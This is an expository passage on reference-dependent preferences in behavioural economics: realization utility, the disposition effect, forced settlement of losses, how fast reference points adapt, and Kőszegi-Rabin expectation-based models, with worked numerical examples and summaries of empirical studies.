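The economists Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong offer an answer in their theory of realization utility, which assumes that investors feel a burst of pleasure or pain when they sell, its size depending on the gain or loss since purchase. In the running example, selling at 60 immediately causes the agent pain of 0.74 in value, while holding causes none that day. If the agent has to sell tomorrow, a fair toss for 40 gives it an even chance of avoiding the pain and lowers the expected pain to 0.62. Closing the account would remove the wish to gamble, but the agent would first have to bear the pain of selling.

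This helps explain the disposition effect, the well-documented tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. *Dynamic Trading with Realization Utility* (Dai, Qin and Wang, 2023) compares several versions of the theory, not all of which rule out selling at a loss. If the lines for gains and losses are straight, as in Barberis and Xiong's 2012 model, the investor never willingly sells at a loss. If the loss curve is convex, the investor may accept a moderate loss, because selling resets the reference level and makes future gains possible.

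Dai and colleagues add a trading budget, which an investor can divide between one share and savings. In their example, Andrew has a budget of $100, puts $10 into a share and loses 90% of it. Selling leaves him with $91 to trade with, so he accepts the loss and starts again. Brian has the same budget but puts in $80, and also loses 90%. Selling would leave him with only $28, and the pleasure he could expect from trading with so little doesn't make up for the pain of such a large loss. Because he has lost more of his budget, he keeps his account open until the share has recovered enough to bring the budget to $40, and then sells.

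People often expect to behave better than this. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2024) compared investors' and experimental subjects' plans with what they then did. Both groups planned to continue after gains and stop after losses, but they took their gains early and chased their losses. More people accepted a risk when they could commit to their original plan. People therefore agree more readily to close a losing account if asked before they start than after they have lost.

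### Does forced settlement stop loss chasing?

A rule that closes accounts automatically would take this decision away from the agent. If the rule closed the account after every fall of 10, an agent falling from 130 to 60 would never be more than 10 below its reference point. At 60, just before the account closed for the last time, the reference point would be 70. The agent would give up at most 3.2 in average wealth for a chance to break even, compared with 20 if its reference point had stayed at 130.

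An agent that feels each settled loss separately has a reason to resist frequent settlement, even though settling often removes most of the incentive to gamble. On the exponential curve, seven separate losses of 10 reduce value by a total of 1.50, while a single loss of 70 reduces it by 1.13.

Merkle and colleagues cite a laboratory market in which Martin Weber and Colin Camerer automatically sold everyone's shares after each period, which significantly reduced the disposition effect. In a model by Dai and colleagues, borrowing limits have a similar effect. The limits force the investor to take losses sooner, and the investor expects this and so borrows less from the start.

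The best field evidence comes from *Fully Closed* (Meyer and Pagel, 2022), which studied investors who were forced to sell their holdings in a fund. Those who sold at a gain reinvested 83% of the money on average. Those who sold at a loss reinvested only 40%, and kept the rest in cash, saved it or spent it. Since the investors had not chosen to sell, the difference can't come from cautious people being quicker to sell.

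But reinvesting in a fund differs from gambling for resurrection. Meyer and Pagel treat reinvestment in a similar fund as the sensible response, so by their standard the investors who had realized a loss took too little risk. The die bet in the experiments by Imas and by Merkle and colleagues was also favorable on average. Both sets of results show that a realized loss reduces people's appetite for risk, including risks worth taking, but they don't show that settlement specifically stops people from taking bad bets.

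Zhang, Imas and Clark tested settlement with an unfavorable bet. They gave 689 people who had gambled in the past year nine rounds of a bet that paid 2.5 times the stake with probability one third. The money was hypothetical because the bet lost on average. Everyone was down after six rounds. Half the subjects then withdrew their remaining funds from the simulated gambling website and deposited them on another, while the rest saw their balance and carried on.

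Among gamblers without gambling problems, cashing out lowered the next bet by 6.9% of the balance (95% interval 1.0% to 12.8%). The estimated reduction was 1.9% for people at risk and 5.5% for people with gambling problems, and neither was statistically significant. Cashing out may still lower bets among people with gambling problems. Their estimate is close to the one for gamblers without problems, but the interval runs from a reduction of 14% to an increase of 3%. The experiment found no reliable difference between the groups.

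The study also tested whether cashing out worked by closing a mental account, and found little sign that it did. Of the people who had cashed out, 64% remembered their balance correctly, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. But people who remembered it correctly didn't change their bets by a significantly different amount from people who didn't. When Zhang and colleagues asked subjects who had cashed out to divide the nine bets into sessions, only 112 of 356 drew the single line at the withdrawal that the theory predicts, and those 112 changed their bets no more than the others did.

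If cashing out doesn't work by closing an account, it may work because people who settle have less money to bet. This can't explain the laboratory results. In both Imas's experiments and those of Merkle and colleagues, everyone had the same maximum bet in the last round, and people with paper losses had lost as much as those who paid up. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, both groups could bet the same percentages of what they had left. In a casino, though, having less money may well be part of the explanation.

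Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. Merkle and colleagues showed everyone their earnings and kept the time between rounds equal, but only one group had to count out lost money and hand it over. Doing so could make a loss more vivid and the person more careful without changing their reference point. A useful test would have the other group also count out the money they had lost, then put it back in the envelope. If they then bet as cautiously as the people who paid, the transfer itself would not explain the caution.

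A realized loss can also change how people judge their own skill. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, propose that investors judge their skill by the gains and losses they have realized, and give too little weight to their whole portfolio's performance. They found that people who more often sold at a gain were overconfident, and in their experiments this led to more risk-taking. A forced loss could therefore make investors more cautious by lowering their confidence in their own ability. This may partly explain the behavior of Meyer and Pagel's investors, though it is unlikely to explain bets on a die.

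An agent that is behind and knows its account will close at the end of the day will accept unfavorable odds on the day's last bet, because that bet is its last chance to avoid realizing the loss. Merkle and colleagues make a similar point about the last round of their experiment, where a bet that could turn an overall loss into a gain should be especially attractive. Settling accounts on a fixed schedule may therefore encourage gambling just before each deadline, unless the rule settles often enough to keep losses small or stops the agent from betting once it has fallen behind.

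## How fast reference points adapt, and whether gains and losses differ

A reference point can also move toward the present position without any sale or settlement, because people get used to having less. Under the updating rule given earlier, it covers a fixed share of the remaining distance each period. People may get used to gains and losses at different speeds, so the rule now needs a gain rate for when the present position is above the reference point and a loss rate for when it is below.

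If the reference point begins at the starting position, several familiar reference points are limiting cases of this rule.

| Gain rate | Loss rate | Resulting reference point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Present position (current status quo) |
| 0 | 0 | Starting point |
| 1 | 0 | Past peak |
| 0 | 1 | Lowest level so far |

An agent of the last kind never stays in the loss domain for more than one period. Most people probably lie between these extremes.

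Suppose the agent that started with 100, rose to 130 and fell to 60 has a gain rate of 0.71 and a loss rate of 0.42. After one period at 130, its reference point is 121, so the fall leaves the agent 61 below its reference point. Over the next three periods the reference point drops to 96, 81 and 72. If the two rates were swapped, the reference point would rise only to 113 before the fall and would drop to 64 within two periods after it. Fast adaptation to gains makes the later loss larger, and slow adaptation to losses makes it last longer.

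### How long a loss lasts

Suppose an agent's wealth falls from its reference point of 100 to 60 and stays there. After t periods, its wealth is 40 × (1 − loss rate)^t below its reference point. If the loss rate is between 0 and 1, this distance never reaches zero, but it eventually becomes too small to matter. To show how soon, the table gives the distance at three loss rates. The figure in brackets is the most expected wealth the agent would give up for a chance to break even, calculated as before from the exponential value function.

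| Periods since the loss | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.42 | Rate 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (12.2) | 40 (12.2) | 40 (12.2) |
| 1 | 36 (11.0) | 23.2 (7.3) | 11.6 (3.7) |
| 3 | 29.2 (9.1) | 7.8 (2.5) | 1.0 (0.3) |
| 10 | 13.9 (4.5) | 0.2 (0.1) | under 0.1 (under 0.1) |

The agent comes within 1 of its reference point after 3 periods at the fastest rate, 7 at the middle one and 36 at the slowest. A small lucky gain can also lift the agent out of the loss domain early if it has mostly adapted. After three periods at a rate of 0.42, a gain of 10 is enough, while at a rate of 0.1 the same gain would leave the agent 19 short of its reference point.

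Repeated losses keep the agent below its reference point even if it adapts quickly. If a wealthy agent loses 5 every period, its distance below the reference point just after each loss settles at 5 divided by the adaptation rate. This distance is about 7 at a rate of 0.71, about 12 at 0.42, and 50 at 0.1.

### Measuring the two rates

The rates of 0.71 and 0.42 come from a questionnaire in *Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2007). Finance students imagined buying a share for $30 and learning a month later that it had risen to $36. They then named the price today that would make them just as happy again, and their average answer was $40.24. If happiness depends on the distance from the reference point, $40.24 must be as far above the new reference point as $36 was above $30. The new reference point is therefore $34.24, a rise of $4.24 after a gain of $6. Other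 students imagined a fall to $24 and named the price that would make them just as sad again. Their average of $21.49 implies that the reference point moved down by only $2.51.

In another version, the student sold the share after the first change and bought it back at the same price. The reference point then moved $5.84 after the gain and $3.07 after the loss, as one would expect if a sale closes a mental account.

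This asymmetry can leave an agent dissatisfied even if its outcomes have no trend. Suppose its outcome alternates between 100 and 110, with a gain rate of 0.71 and a loss rate of 0.42. Its reference point soon swings between about 105.0 and 108.5, averaging 106.7, while the average outcome is 105. Each rise to 110 brings a gain of 5.0. Each return to 100 brings a loss of 8.5, which gives the agent a reason to gamble every other period even though it has lost nothing over time.

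In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation*, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2008) asked students in the United States, China and Korea the same questions. Measured in dollars, the reference point again moved further after gains than after losses in both the American and the Asian samples. In the Asian sample, it moved $6.15 after a gain of $6, overshooting the current price.

A simpler reading of these answers is that people compare percentages. A share that has risen from $30 to $36 has gained 20%, and another 20% rise would take it to $43.20. A share that has fallen from $30 to $24 has lost 20%, and another 20% fall would take it to $19.20. Someone who compares percentages and adapts fully to both changes would therefore seem to have moved their reference point by $7.20 after the gain and $4.80 after the loss. The next table recalculates the rates on this assumption.

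| Questionnaire | Gain rate, dollars | Loss rate, dollars | Gain rate, percentages | Loss rate, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| First study, share sold and rebought | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| First study, one of two shares held | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Later study, United States | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Later study, China and Korea | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

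Thinking in percentages removes the overshoot and shrinks the asymmetry in the first study. In both samples of the second study, it slightly reverses the asymmetry. With rates of 0.59 for gains and 0.52 for losses, the agent alternating between 100 and 110 would have an average reference point of 105.4, barely above its average outcome of 105. The questionnaires are therefore much stronger evidence for partial adaptation than for a difference between gains and losses.

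### Real money and an ambiguous calculation

Arkes and colleagues also ran a trading experiment with 100 students, whose pay depended on their decisions. A share bought at $20 had risen to $26 and would next pay either $30 or $22, with equal chances. Another, also bought at $20, had fallen to $14 and would pay either $18 or $10. Students named the lowest price at which they would sell, under rules that made it best to answer truthfully. The researchers calculated which reference point would make that price as attractive as keeping the share. By this measure, the reference point moved $5.75 after the $6 gain and $5.13 after the $6 loss, so adaptation was nearly complete in both directions and only slightly greater after the gain.

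However, the calculation often has two solutions. The researchers used a power function with an exponent of 0.2, because larger exponents left some answers with no solution. With this exponent, a student who asks $24.77 for the share that has risen could have a reference point of either $24.77 or the original $20. A student who had no reference point and asked for the average payoff of $26 would appear to have adapted almost perfectly.

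The reported averages imply that students wanted roughly $25.75 for the share worth $26 on average, and $14.87 for the one worth $14. They were more reluctant to part with the share that had lost money, which fits a reference point that had not fully adapted, but we can't tell from these prices how far it had moved.

The same problem affects the trading experiment in the later study, which used an exponent of 0.5. Selling and rebuying the share slightly increased the calculated adaptation among Americans and reduced it among Chinese and Korean students. Arkes and colleagues suggest that the interruption drew attention to the price change, and that the Asian students were more inclined to expect a reversal. If so, a sale can increase or reduce adaptation, depending on what people expect the price to do next.

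### Do people adapt in the way that feels best?

Arkes and colleagues explain faster adaptation to gains by how it makes people feel. The value curve flattens as gains grow, so two separate gains of 3 feel better than one gain of 6. A person who moves the reference point up after the first gain therefore enjoys the next one more. But one loss of 6 hurts less than two separate losses of 3, so after a loss it hurts less to leave the reference point where it was and treat the losses as one.

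This explanation predicts the size of the reference point's shift as well as its direction. For their trading experiment, Arkes and colleagues calculated which reference point would give the greatest total value, using the power function with an exponent of 0.88 and a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. The best shift was about $2 after the gain (the exact optimum is $1.60) and zero after the loss. The shifts they inferred were larger, at $5.75 after the gain and $5.13 after the loss.

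Even without further risk, the theory can't explain the reference point moving by more than half the gain, because splitting a gain gives the most pleasure when the two parts are equal. In the questionnaire, it moved by 71%. Arkes and colleagues accept that a "sense of reality" must also pull the reference point toward the present price. But then the sense of reality explains most of the movement, and the pursuit of good feelings explains at most the difference in adaptation between gains and losses.

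The explanation also doesn't account well for the differences between countries. The later study attributes the Asian students' greater adaptation to their lower loss aversion, which supposedly makes it less painful to accept a loss. At stakes of $25, their average loss-aversion coefficient was 1.55, compared with 1.89 for the Americans. But under the study's own formula, not adapting is still the best response to a loss at a coefficient of 1.55, so lower loss aversion can't explain why the Asian students adapted more to losses.

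Attention might also explain why people adapt faster to gains than to losses. Arkes and colleagues cite a model by Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi in which looking at a portfolio speeds up adaptation, and investors look more often when the market is rising. Real investors could therefore adapt faster to gains even if none of them adjusted a reference point to feel better. This explanation doesn't apply to the students, who all saw the new price whether it had risen or fallen.

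### The first price keeps its influence

Both versions of the updating rule are recursive, meaning the new reference point depends only on the old one and the latest outcome. Earlier prices affect the new reference point only through the old one, and their influence fades with every update.

Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, tested how people combine a series of prices into a reference point. They showed 55 students in Mannheim 63 price charts and asked at what selling price they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. Many charts came in pairs that differed in only one respect. In one pair, both charts ended at €200 and had the same high, low and average, but the purchase price was €250 in one and €150 in the other. The average reference points were €235 and €182, respectively.

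Across all the charts, the purchase price had a weight of about 50%, the latest price about 30%, and the prices in between shared the remaining 20%. In charts with six to ten prices, the purchase price still had a weight of 47% and the latest price 34%. A recursive rule that gives the latest price 34% would leave the purchase price with 2% to 13%.

The order of the middle prices also tests whether reference prices are recursive. One chart ran 200, 150, 150, 200, 250, 250, 200, and its partner had the highs before the lows. A recursive rule with a rate of 0.34 puts the reference point about €27 higher in the first chart, because the highs are more recent. Baucells and colleagues found no systematic effect of order in five such pairs, and the only significant difference was in the opposite direction. The published 2011 version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, concludes that the weights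 on the middle prices do not decay, so reference prices are not recursive.

In the working paper's example, an investor buys at €100 and sees the price fall to €90. The new price gets a weight of 38%, so the reference point drops to €96.23. When the price then rises to €110, the weight of the €90 falls to 9%. Under a recursive rule with the same weights on the latest prices, it would still be 25%. A price after the purchase loses most of its influence once a newer one arrives, while the purchase price keeps much of its influence.

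How fast the reference point adapts affects how long people gamble. Suppose an agent bought at 100 and the price has been 60 ever since. If the first price has a weight of 47%, the agent's reference point would still be about 79, and it would accept a gamble that lowers its expected wealth by as much as 6 for a chance to get back to 79. Under the updating rule with a loss rate of 0.42, it would have almost no temptation to gamble after seven periods.

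The average weights may also describe many individuals poorly, because people differ widely. When Baucells and colleagues grouped their subjects, 16 relied mainly on the purchase price, 8 mainly on the current price, and 30 on a mixture.

The Mannheim data offer some support for faster adaptation to gains. Compared with a flat chart at €200, a temporary rise to €250 raised the reference point by €6.11, while a temporary fall to €150 lowered it by €4.15. Both changes were 25%, so thinking in percentages can't explain the gap. But the effects are small, and Baucells and colleagues don't report a test of the difference between them.

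Riley, Summers and Duxbury (2020), in *Capital Gains Overhang with a Dynamic Reference Point*, repeated the exercise with 169 people who had traded shares or funds, using charts of real prices over periods from six months to five years. The purchase price had a weight of 0.33, the highest price 0.29, the final price 0.23 and the lowest price 0.14. The highest price having more weight than the lowest is consistent with faster adaptation to gains. But in real price charts these four prices move together, so their separate weights are less certain than in the Mannheim design.

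Neither study shows how reference points fade over time in ordinary life. The subjects took in a whole chart within seconds, with the purchase price visible, so they had no chance to forget it. An investor whose brokerage app always displays the purchase price may be in a similar position, but someone who has lived on a lower income for a year is not.

### Adaptation outside the laboratory

*Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) studied a television game show in which contestants repeatedly choose between a cash offer and playing on for an unknown prize. Contestants took more risk after bad luck had put their earlier expectations out of reach, and also after unusually good luck. A reference point that adjusts slowly can explain both. Contestants who have had bad luck still feel behind and want to recover, while those who have had good luck still see part of their winnings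 as a gain, which cushions any later loss. Arkes and colleagues give the same explanation for the house-money effect, the tendency to take more risk after winning.

The stakes were large and real, unlike those in the questionnaires. But we can't tell from the show what contestants compared their offers with. It could have been their earlier position in the game or the prize they had expected to win.

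Two other field studies give a better idea of how long adaptation takes, although they measure effort, not gambling. DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2016), in *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, studied unemployed people in Hungary. In their model, people search hard just after losing a job because their income has fallen below what they are used to, and they search less as they get used to the lower income. They search harder again as a cut in unemployment benefits approaches, then less once they are used to the lower payments.

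In the model, the reference point is instead the average income over the past N periods, according to *参照点依存ジョブ・サーチ* (2018), a Japanese review of the study. After a permanent fall in income, the reference point drops in equal steps and matches the new income after N periods. If N were six months, an agent whose income fell by 40 would be 20 below its reference point after three months and level with it after six.

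DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the reference point adjusts slowly, and their model fits the rate at which people leave unemployment substantially better than most standard models. One alternative fits about as well, but they consider it inconsistent with other evidence. DellaVigna, Heining and colleagues later surveyed 6,349 unemployed people in Germany about their search effort, twice a week for four months. In *Evidence on Job Search Models from a Survey of Unemployed Workers*, they report that effort rose until benefits ran out and fell afterward, as reference dependence predicts. A model in which searching gets harder or easier over time also fits this pattern.

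Taxi drivers' reference points seem to adapt within a single shift. *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) finds that after 8.5 hours of work, a driver who has earned 10% more than otherwise is 3% more likely to stop for the day. If the extra money came in during the last hour, the driver is 10% more likely to stop. Earnings from the first four hours have little or no effect, which suggests that drivers have already included them in what they expect to earn that day.

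These findings are compatible because getting used to a day's takings is different from getting used to a monthly income. But they show that an adaptation rate means little without a unit of time. A rate of 0.42 an hour would end most gambling for resurrection overnight, while the same rate per year would leave someone trying to recover a loss for several years.

### What makes losing investors give up

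If adaptation weakens the desire to break even, investors who have adapted to a loss should be more willing to sell. Lee, Kräussl and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?*, and the results were more complicated. They gave 111 Dutch students a hypothetical share that lost between 5% and 40% of its value over one to five periods, then stayed fairly steady, then fell again. Before each decision to hold or sell, the students gave the price that would satisfy them and the price at which they would sell. The researchers used changes in these answers to track the reference point.

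Lee and colleagues report that students adapted more after larger losses and, to a lesser extent, after more time in a losing position. Pessimism predicted selling, most strongly among students who had adapted least, but adaptation alone did not. Adding the combination of pessimism and low adaptation to the statistical model raised the share of variation in selling it explained from 9% to 38%.

If the value function is convex over losses, the investors who have adapted least should instead be the most willing to hold on, even at somewhat poor odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that once losses are very large, each further unit starts to hurt more than the last, so an investor who hasn't adapted and fears another fall has a strong reason to get out. They cite several studies that found this pattern, which would limit gambling for resurrection.

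Their measure leaves room for doubt, however, because the price at which someone hopes to sell depends partly on where they think the price is going. The researchers observed both adaptation and pessimism but controlled neither. A student who still wanted $33 for a share but no longer believed it would recover may simply have seen little reason to wait.

### When the agent does not foresee its own adaptation

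People overestimate how strong their emotional reactions will be and how long they will last, according to a review by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert that Lee and colleagues cite. An agent that makes this mistake will give up too much to undo a loss that would soon have stopped hurting.

Suppose the agent has fallen from 100 to 60 and its loss rate is 0.42. It can stake everything on a 50% chance of getting back to 100, a bet that loses 10 on average. While its reference point is still 100, it takes the bet, because it accepts any chance above 48%. If it waited one period, its reference point would drop to 83 and it would turn down the same bet, because it would then require a chance of at least 56%.

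An agent that foresaw this would be more cautious from the start. Suppose it gives equal weight to how it will feel in each future period and knows that the pain of being at either 60 or 0 would fade. It now requires at least a 0.53 chance of winning, so it refuses the bet. The most expected value it would give up to gamble falls from 12.2 to 7.0. The agent is more cautious because, as both losses fade, they move into the nearly straight part of the curve, where there is less to gain from an unfavorable gamble.

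A waiting period can have the same effect on an agent that lacks this foresight. In the example, a delay of one period is enough to prevent the bet, provided the agent can't commit itself in advance. At a loss rate of 0.1, the same delay wouldn't prevent it, because the agent would still accept a chance of 0.50 after one period.

If people don't foresee that their reference point will adapt, they should plan to gamble after a loss and then lose interest. The investors and experimental subjects studied by Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues instead planned to stop after losses and then chased them. They apparently underestimated how much a loss would tempt them to gamble. A waiting period helps with that only if their reference point moves down while they wait.

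## Expectations as reference points, and setbacks that were foreseen

If an agent compares its position with what it expected, its reference point can move before a loss as well as after it. An agent that expected to fall to 60 may have little to win back once it does. This suggests that warning people about a loss could stop them from gambling to recover it. But the warning has to change what they expect, and people who expect a loss may still gamble.

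### A reference point made of several outcomes

Kőszegi and Rabin set out their theory of expectations in 2006. A year later, Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, applied it to gambles over money. In their model, an outcome has two kinds of value. Consumption utility is the ordinary value of having the money, and for stakes of a few hundred dollars it is nearly proportional to the amount. Gain-loss utility is the pleasure or pain of getting more or less than the reference level:

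utility of wealth w, given reference level r = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

Here m is consumption utility, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is a value curve like the one used so far.

The reference point is what the person recently believed they would get. A person who was unsure has several reference levels. They compare the outcome with each level and weight each comparison by the probability they had given that level. Someone who expected an even chance of 100 or nothing, and then receives 50, has gained 50 compared with nothing and lost 50 compared with 100. On the exponential curve, these comparisons are worth 0.39 and −0.89, for an average of −0.25, so the person feels a loss even though 50 is what they expected on average.

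An agent's reference point depends on its recent beliefs, which may differ from its current ones. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone who has long expected $100 and learns, five minutes before it is due, that it will not arrive. The person immediately stops expecting the money but still feels its absence as a loss five minutes later. Similarly, an agent that has just fallen to 60 knows its current level, but its reference point still reflects what it believed before the fall.

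Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people correctly predict both their circumstances and their own choices. The implications depend on when people choose. A person who decides at the last minute can't change what they have been expecting, so they pick the best option given those expectations. They can therefore expect to follow a plan only if they will still want to carry it out when the time comes. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan an unacclimating personal equilibrium. There may be several, and the one with the highest expected utility is the preferred personal equilibrium.

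A person who makes a binding decision long before the outcome has time to get used to it, so the decision shapes the expectations against which they will judge the result. The best choice, given this effect, is called a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium. The concept fits most insurance policies. It fits last-minute insurance on a rental car less well, because the buyer has little time to adjust their expectations.

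### Paying $55 to avoid an even chance of losing $100

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the model with a person who can pay $55 to insure against a 50% chance of losing $100. The table shows this choice using figures common in this literature, in which each dollar gained adds 1 to gain-loss utility and each dollar lost subtracts 3. When the value of the money itself is included, a loss matters twice as much as a gain of the same size. For simplicity, these amounts per dollar stay the same however large the gain or loss.

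| What the person expected | Utility of paying $55 | Utility of taking the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To lose nothing | −220 | −200 | Takes the risk |
| To pay $55 | −55 | −90 | Pays |
| To take the risk | −115 | −100 | Takes the risk |

In the first row, the risk comes as a surprise, and the payment counts as a loss of $55. With straight lines, the person refuses only because $55 is more than the average loss of $50. With a convex loss region, they would refuse even some payments below $50. On the exponential curve, counting only gain-loss utility, they would pay at most about $38.

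A person who expected to pay $55 doesn't feel the payment as a loss. Going uninsured would give them an even chance of ending up $55 better off or $45 worse off than they expected, and loss aversion makes that unattractive. The person in the last row expected to take the risk, so paying would rule out the good outcome they had partly counted on.

The person would therefore carry out either plan, paying or taking the risk, if they expected to. Paying leaves them with −55 and taking the risk with −100, so someone who plans ahead buys the insurance. Kőszegi and Rabin use this result to explain why people often gamble when an experimenter confronts them with a likely loss, yet buy overpriced service contracts as consumers to avoid losses they can foresee.

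Planning isn't enough if the insurance costs $80. A person who can commit early will still buy it, because −80 is better than −100. But a person who can back out at the last minute will do so, because once they expect to pay $80, the risk offers an even chance of saving it and is worth −40. They know this, so they can't sincerely expect to pay, and they end up with −100 instead of the −80 they would get if they could commit.

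### How likely the fall had seemed

Suppose the agent now at 60 had given probability q to keeping 100 and probability 1 − q to falling to 60. It can keep the 60 or take a fair gamble that leaves it with 100 with probability 0.6 and with nothing otherwise. The next table gives the gain-loss utility of both options against each reference level.

| Option | Compared with 100 | Compared with 60 |
|---|---|---|
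| Stay at 60 | −0.74 | 0 |
| Fair gamble between 100 and 0 | −0.57 | −0.21 |

The agent weights the first column by q and the second by 1 − q. Gambling improves the first comparison by 0.17 and worsens the second by 0.21, so the agent gambles only if q is above about 0.55. If q is lower, it refuses every fair gamble that can't take its wealth below zero. Consumption utility doesn't affect this threshold if it is proportional to money, because a fair gamble leaves average wealth at 60. The threshold is almost the same for a larger fall, at 0.56 if the agent had thought it might keep 130.

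The agent's expectations also change the odds it will accept. The table shows the smallest chance of reaching 100 at which it would stake all 60, again counting only gain-loss utility.

| Probability given to keeping 100 | Smallest chance accepted | Effect on average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | Loses 12.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | Loses 9.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | Loses 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | Gains 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | Gains 8.3 |
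| 0 | 0.75 | Gains 15.5 |

An agent that had given the fall a one-in-ten chance behaves much like one that had never considered it. The agent will refuse a gamble at fair odds only if it had thought the fall nearly as likely as not.

Loss aversion canceled out when the agent's only reference point was 100, but it now affects whether the agent takes a break-even gamble. Compared with 60, the gamble can bring either a gain or a loss, and a more loss-averse agent dislikes that mixture more. An agent with a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.5 takes the fair gamble if q is above 0.39, while one with a coefficient of 3 takes it only if q is above 0.60.

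Kőszegi and Rabin draw a similar conclusion about investors. Most people who buy shares or houses expect to make money, so an unexpected loss should make them willing to gamble. Someone who knowingly buys a very risky share has already allowed for a loss and should be less eager to take chances to break even. The theory also predicts that investors will sometimes hold on to a share that has risen. An investor who bought at 100 and confidently expected 130 would experience a price of 110 as a loss.

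### When the agent expects to gamble

Even an agent that was certain it would fall to 60 must still predict what it will do next. If it expects to stay there, its reference point is 60, and it refuses the fair gamble. If it expects to take the gamble, its reference point becomes a 0.6 chance of 100 and a 0.4 chance of nothing. Staying at 60 is then worth −0.26 and gambling is worth −0.19, so it gambles.

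The agent would therefore carry out either plan. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that it picks the better one. Here that is staying, because the agent loses no gain-loss utility by staying at 60 when it expects to stay. But an agent in the habit of chasing losses may expect to chase the next one. On this curve, an agent that plans to gamble after a fall will do so, however likely the fall was.

A binding promise not to gamble can help. Given the chance to make one before it learns whether it will fall, the agent does so if q is below about 0.66. Without that option, it refuses the gamble only if q is below 0.55. An agent with a q of 0.6 would therefore like to promise not to gamble, but it will gamble after a fall if nothing holds it to the promise. If q is above 0.66, the agent prefers to keep the gamble available because it expects to need it only rarely.

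### Expecting risk also makes an agent bolder

A warning may not make an agent more cautious about every bet. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, when the effects of gains and losses are each proportional to their size, someone who expected risk is at least as willing to accept a gamble as someone who expected a fixed amount. If an agent expected either a good or a bad result, some of the gamble's losses only reduce a gain and some of its winnings cancel a loss, so the gamble adds less disappointment than it would for someone who expected a fixed amount.

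The effect can be large. In one of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, a person with about $1 million faces an even chance of ending up $100 above or below that amount. If they foresee the gamble and can insure against it, they will pay up to $48 to avoid it. If they also face an unavoidable risk of around $100 either way, they will pay only up to $8.54, and if the unavoidable risk is around $1,000, only up to 56 cents.

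A person who is surprised can have the opposite preference. If they had expected to receive the higher of the two amounts for certain, they would give up the gamble only for a sure payment $33 above its average value. Someone who had expected a wide range of outcomes is close to neutral about small bets, so after a loss they feel little urge to win the money back and little reluctance to bet again.

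An agent that was only partly warned of a loss is more willing to gamble afterward than one that was certain of it. In the running example, an agent certain that it would fall to 60 needs a 0.75 chance of winning before it gambles, while an agent that had thought the fall only 50% likely needs a 0.61 chance. The second agent won't take a fair bet, but it will take some favorable bets that the first would refuse. Senn (2015) derives a related prediction from the model, that people should be more willing to take risks before an existing risk has been resolved than afterward.

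Expectations matter less when the stakes are very large. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a person who could win or lose $500,000 will pay between about $128,000 and $139,000 to avoid the gamble, whatever they had expected. At that scale, the ordinary value of money outweighs gain-loss utility.

### Do people judge outcomes by what they expected?

The prediction that expecting risk makes people bolder has good experimental support. In *An Endowment Effect for Risk* (Sprenger, 2010), one group of students chose between a fixed sure payment, such as $10, and a gamble whose chance of winning $30 rose from one choice to the next. Another group chose between a fixed gamble, such as an even chance of $30 or nothing, and a sure payment that rose.

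Expected utility theory and standard prospect theory predict that both groups will have the same attitude to risk. But the students with a fixed sure payment were clearly averse to risk, while those with a fixed gamble were close to neutral. The odds of a risk-averse answer were three to four times as high in the first group. The main experiment had 136 participants. Sprenger found a similar difference among another 76 students who answered both kinds of question.

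This is what Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts if people treat the fixed option as what they expect. It contradicts the preferred personal equilibrium version of the model, in which expectations come from the option people plan to choose, so it shouldn't matter which option the experimenter holds fixed. Sprenger suggests that people take their reference point from whatever they focus on first. If so, the way a choice is presented after a loss could matter as much as any earlier warning. A trader asked whether to close a losing position may take the open position as the reference point, and be more willing to keep the risk than a trader asked whether to open the same position. Sprenger's students were choosing between gains, though, so this extension to losses is untested here.

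*Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility* (Smith, 2018) came closer to comparing expected with unexpected disappointments. Students in Arizona each drew one marble from a bag of ten, and a blue marble won them a water bottle. Some bags held one blue marble and others held seven, so the chance of winning was either 10% or 70%. After the draw, Smith surprised the students with a chance to buy or sell the bottle.

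With typical values for loss aversion, the model predicts that students who had just missed out on a 70% chance of getting the bottle would pay about 55% more for it than those who had never had much hope. In fact, they were willing to pay $4.22 on average, compared with $4.12 for the others. By contrast, owning the bottle raised its value to students by about $3.

But only 29 students were potential buyers, and their offers varied widely. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −$2.70 to $2.90, so the experiment can't rule out the predicted difference of about $2.30. Smith also considers that the students may have had too little time to absorb their chances, or may instead have adopted a new reference point as soon as they saw the marble. If people generally update that fast, an unexpected loss would only briefly tempt them to gamble.

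Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, tested whether beliefs need to "sink in" before they affect behavior. A coin toss gave each participant either a water bottle or a chocolate bar. Some then had a five-in-six chance of being allowed to swap it later, and others had a one-in-six chance. If people grow attached to what they expect to keep, the group with the one-in-six chance should be at least as attached to their items as the other group.

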